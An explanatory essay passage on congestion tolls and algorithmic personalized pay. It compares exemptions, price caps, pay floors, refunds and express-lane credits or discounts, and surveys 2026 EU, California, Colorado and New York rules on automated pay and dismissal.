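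Another answer is to offer an exemption that is worth little to people who do not need it. In the nurse's case, the toll is $8 from 5:30 to 7:30. The operator could offer a free pass that lets a driver choose one half-hour in which she pays $4, on the condition that she pays $12 during the rest of the peak. The nurse, who crosses 150 times a year at about 6:31, would save $600. A consultant who makes 200 peak trips a year, spread evenly over the four half-hours, would save $200 in his chosen half-hour but pay $600 more in the others, so he would decline the pass.

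The pass requires no proof, but it selects people with regular habits, some of whom have alternatives. It would attract the hospital accountant who drives at half past six because he likes to, but not a nurse on rotating shifts. Fair workweek laws that let workers refuse a closing shift followed by an opening shift apply the idea better. Workers who refuse lose the pay for that shift, so few would pretend that they cannot work it.

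### The risk of being found

Everything so far assumes that whoever finds the constraint wants to help, but the payer in Dogan and colleagues' model looks for the smallest bonus that will produce the choice it wants. A person gains when the other side does not know the least she would accept, and economists call this gain "information rent." If the employer in the commuting example starts by offering $12, the commuter gains $5. Once the employer has learned her preferences, it can offer just over $7 and leave her with almost no gain.

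Constrained people have more to lose from disclosing their constraint, because the record that would justify exempting the nurse also shows a private road operator that she will pay more. A public agency could hold the shift records and tell the operator only which vehicles qualify for the lower toll, but even that list identifies the drivers who cannot avoid the toll. This arrangement would protect them only if the operator could not change what they pay.

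This seems a strong reason to decide how an operator may use such information before the operator collects any. It is also a reason to prefer designs that don't need this information.

### Price caps and advance notice

A price cap protects people whether or not anyone knows they are constrained. Its cost depends on how quickly delay rises with traffic. The table applies a $5 cap to two of the roads described earlier, each with 60 drivers who cannot change their behavior and 40 who can. On one road every trip does $6 of harm, and the other is close to gridlock.

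| | Steady harm | Close to gridlock |
|---|---|---|
| Best toll | $6 | $10.71 |
| Net gain at the best toll | $28.80 | $386 |
| Net gain with a $5 cap | $28 | $276 |
| Tolls the cap saves the 60 drivers | $60 | $343 |

On the first road, the cap costs society 80 cents and saves the people with no alternative $60. On the second, it costs society $110, and slower traffic offsets part of the $343 that the 60 drivers save. Washington State faced this problem on Interstate 405 before it raised the toll ceiling there. A cap does the most good where software sets tolls to meet a traffic target. The $12.50 toll that removed 20 trips from the first road left society $5 worse off, so a $6 cap would have helped both the 60 drivers and everyone else.

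Advance notice has a different drawback, because a price announced last month cannot reflect today's traffic. Suppose each trip does $2 of harm on quiet days and $10 on busy days, and both kinds of day are equally common. A toll equal to each day's harm per trip produces an average net gain of $41.60. A fixed toll of $6 produces $28.80, because it deters too many people on quiet days and too few on busy ones.

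But advance notice also gives people time to make other arrangements. If a predictable toll let 20 of the 60 fixed drivers find a colleague to ride with or change a shift, and they then responded like the flexible drivers, the average gain would rise to $43.20, making the slower price better than the one that changes daily. No study cited here has measured how many drivers could adjust with a month's notice, and the number probably varies a lot between a city with good trains and one without.

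### Pay floors

For pay, the equivalent of a price cap is a floor. Whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, as economists often warn, depends on how the employer sets pay. In the earlier example, an hour's work is worth $30 to the employer, who maximizes profit by paying 100 workers $15 an hour. Suppose the lowest pay workers would accept is spread evenly from zero upward, so that 200 people would work for $30 or less. The last column adds up the difference between each worker's pay and the least she would accept.

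| | Workers hired | Employer's profit per hour | Workers' gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wage for all | 100 | $1,500 | $750 |
| Same wage for all, $18 floor | 120 | $1,440 | $1,080 |
| Personalized pay | 200 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Personalized pay, $18 floor | 200 | $1,920 | $1,080 |

When the employer pays everyone the same wage, the wage floor raises employment, because the employer no longer saves money by keeping pay low and hiring fewer workers. An employer that can perfectly personalize pay hires everyone worth hiring but keeps the whole benefit. Adding the floor then moves $1,080 an hour to the workers without eliminating any jobs.

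Pay floors can do harm if they are too high. If a passenger will pay only $10 for a trip, a floor of $11 prevents it, even though a driver would have accepted $9. A floor on pay per trip also doesn't cover time spent waiting, which seems to have caused most of the fall in British Uber drivers' hourly pay. To protect hourly pay, a floor would have to cover all the time drivers spend logged in, and the platform would then have a reason to limit how many can log in at once. Such a limit would take away some of the freedom to choose their hours that makes the work possible for parents with a school run.

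### Refunds

A refund can repay people without weakening the toll, as long as the amount does not depend on how much they drive. If the operator returns half of every toll, drivers will treat a $6 toll as a $3 one, and the net gain on the road with steady harm will fall from $28.80 to $21.60.

The Stanford refund scheme from the previous section would give lower-income drivers more than they pay in tolls. *Credit-Based vs. Discount-Based Congestion Pricing* (Chiu, Jalota and Pavone, 2026) places work of this kind among several schemes that pay out toll revenue in lump sums and can improve both efficiency and fairness in traffic models. These schemes use tolls to manage traffic and lump sums to offset the burden on drivers. The models do not count the efficiency lost when the city gives up other uses of the money.

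Targeting the refund makes it cheaper. One estimate for California suggests that freeway tolls might unduly burden 13% of households. If those households paid as much in tolls as the average household, refunding their tolls in full would take 13% of the revenue. Exempting them from the toll would cost more, because those who could travel at another time would no longer have a reason to. Some of the 13% may be able to adjust, and a refund aimed at them could still miss a nurse who cannot adjust but earns slightly too much to qualify.

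### Credits or discounts on express lanes

California already helps low-income drivers use express lanes in two ways. On US-101 south of San Francisco, they receive a fixed amount of travel credit. They cannot sell the credit or use it outside the toll lane, so it is worth little to someone who never needs the lane. Elsewhere in the Bay Area, low-income drivers get a percentage off each toll.

Chiu and colleagues compare discount and credit schemes by adding the costs to subsidized drivers and to everyone else, then subtracting toll revenue, with a separate weight on each of the three. They prove that if a dollar of revenue counts for at least as much as a dollar of cost to subsidized drivers, the best discount scheme does at least as well as the best credit scheme. If subsidized drivers' costs count for more, the best credit scheme can do better.

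Discounts have two advantages in the model. They bring in some money from every subsidized trip, and they fill the lane with the subsidized drivers who put the highest dollar value on their time. A 50% discount makes a driver whose time is worth $10 an hour behave as if it were worth $20, because each minute saved now costs her half as much. With the same discount, a driver whose time is worth $5 an hour behaves as if it were worth $10 and stays in the free lanes.

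They then simulated five weekdays on US-101. With equal weight on revenue and on subsidized drivers' costs, and less on everyone else's, the best schemes produced these results:

| | Credits | Discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidized drivers who used the express lane | 52% | 39% |
| Other drivers who used it | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| Average time saved in the lane | 3.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

When revenue counted five times as much as either group's costs, discounts raised 5.3% more money than credits and cost subsidized drivers 1.5% more. When subsidized drivers' costs counted twenty times as much as revenue and other drivers' costs did not count at all, discounts performed 1.7% worse overall than credits. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how revenue and each group's costs are weighted, and the differences are small unless the weights are lopsided.

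The proof assumes that no low-income driver would use the express lane without help. That fits poorly with the evidence from Interstate 405, where people from the poorest neighborhoods paid the most in tolls per day. For people like them, credits have an advantage over discounts that the comparison does not show. A nurse who is running late the day before payday can use a credit she has saved, even if she has no cash. With a discount, she would still have to pay the rest of the toll.

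Drivers just above the income limit do badly under both schemes because they get no help and cannot easily afford the full toll. Chiu and colleagues suggest reducing the subsidy gradually as income rises and combining credits with discounts.

### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have so far done more to regulate how software manages and dismisses workers than how it sets their pay. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million of them according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). It includes measures to determine whether these workers are employees or self-employed. It also gives them rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (*EU pushes nations to redefine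 gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline, and that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having written it into law. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

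If a platform suspends a courier's account because he keeps refusing jobs at three o'clock, the right to human review could help him, since he could tell the reviewer about his son's school. It may do less for the driver with the car payment, because she accepted the $9 offer and may have no decision to contest. Being reclassified as an employee could help her more, because employees are usually entitled to a minimum wage.

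California took a similar approach on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), one of them bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and if they rely mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Together with the state's warehouse quota law, this gives a picker a better chance to explain a slow week. The other three cover layoff notices, emotion-reading surveillance and monitoring in workplace bathrooms, so none of the four addresses personalized pay.

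American states have moved faster on personalized prices for consumers. Maryland has led the spread of such laws, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* (2026). Colorado's legislature tried to cover wages too. Its bill targeted algorithms that set prices or wages for individuals using data observed or inferred about them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting*. The bill would not have banned changing prices, personalized offers or wage differences as such, according to Kilgarriff's *Colorado HB26-1210* (2026). Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, Solomon reported on June 3, 2026, in *Polis vetoes three progressive bills*.

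A New York bill introduced in February 2026 would stop employers from combining a wage-setting algorithm with personal or behavioral data. BillTrack50's *NY S09132* (2026) lists it as in committee.

### What a ban would have to cover

A ban on using workers' financial data would not have stopped the platform in the earlier example from cutting the indebted driver's pay to $9, because the platform used only her record of accepting offers. Most of the state proposals exempt individual wages based on data about the services workers perform, according to the National Law Review. A platform could argue that a record of accepted trips is such data.

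The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, a policy memo from June 2026, is stricter. It lists the factors that may affect pay, such as seniority, skills, night work and openly stated performance measures, and would bar the use of other personal data. A history of accepting low offers is not on the list.

The memo also proposes that employers keep a log of every automated action that affects pay, with the rule and the data behind it. If the log is missing, the law would presume that the worker's reasonable account is right. For app-based work, such a log would need to include the offers that drivers refused.

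In one of the memo's examples, workers at Yale New Haven Health alleged in a class action that timekeeping software deducted meal breaks from their pay even when they had missed or cut short the break. The software made no allowance for a hidden constraint, which is that some workers might be unable to stop for lunch. The memo would let employers keep automatic deductions only if workers can easily confirm or correct the record. Allowing for the constraint this way takes little effort, because workers report it only when it matters and employers can check it against that day's workload.

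### The case against bans

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the law on automated dismissals because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that personalized pay based on surveillance may not yet be widespread outside gig work. It sees this as a reason to act before the practice spreads, but legislators therefore have little evidence of what a ban would achieve in an ordinary shop or hospital.

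The pay-floor example contains a stronger economic objection. In that example, banning personalized pay without adding a floor would reduce the number of workers from 200 to 100. Keeping personalized pay and adding an $18 floor would leave both the employer and the workers better off than the ban would, because the floor protects the workers and personalization creates the extra jobs.

The objection holds only if the software knows exactly what each worker would accept and the law enforces a pay floor for every hour worked. Gig workers often have neither protection nor a pay floor. Simet and Bacciarelli report that many in the EU earn less than the minimum wage. Where legislators cannot secure a floor, a ban at least forces a platform to offer the indebted driver the same pay as the driver with the rival app. In the earlier example, that raises her pay from $9 to $13.

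A broad ban could also block help for the people it is meant to protect. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would stop employers from using parenthood status or a home address to set pay or hours. Read literally, that could prevent scheduling software from keeping a mother's afternoons free for the school run, or from starting a worker's shift after her first bus arrives. Legislators could avoid this by letting a worker supply such facts and allowing her employer to use them only for the accommodation she requests, not to set her pay.
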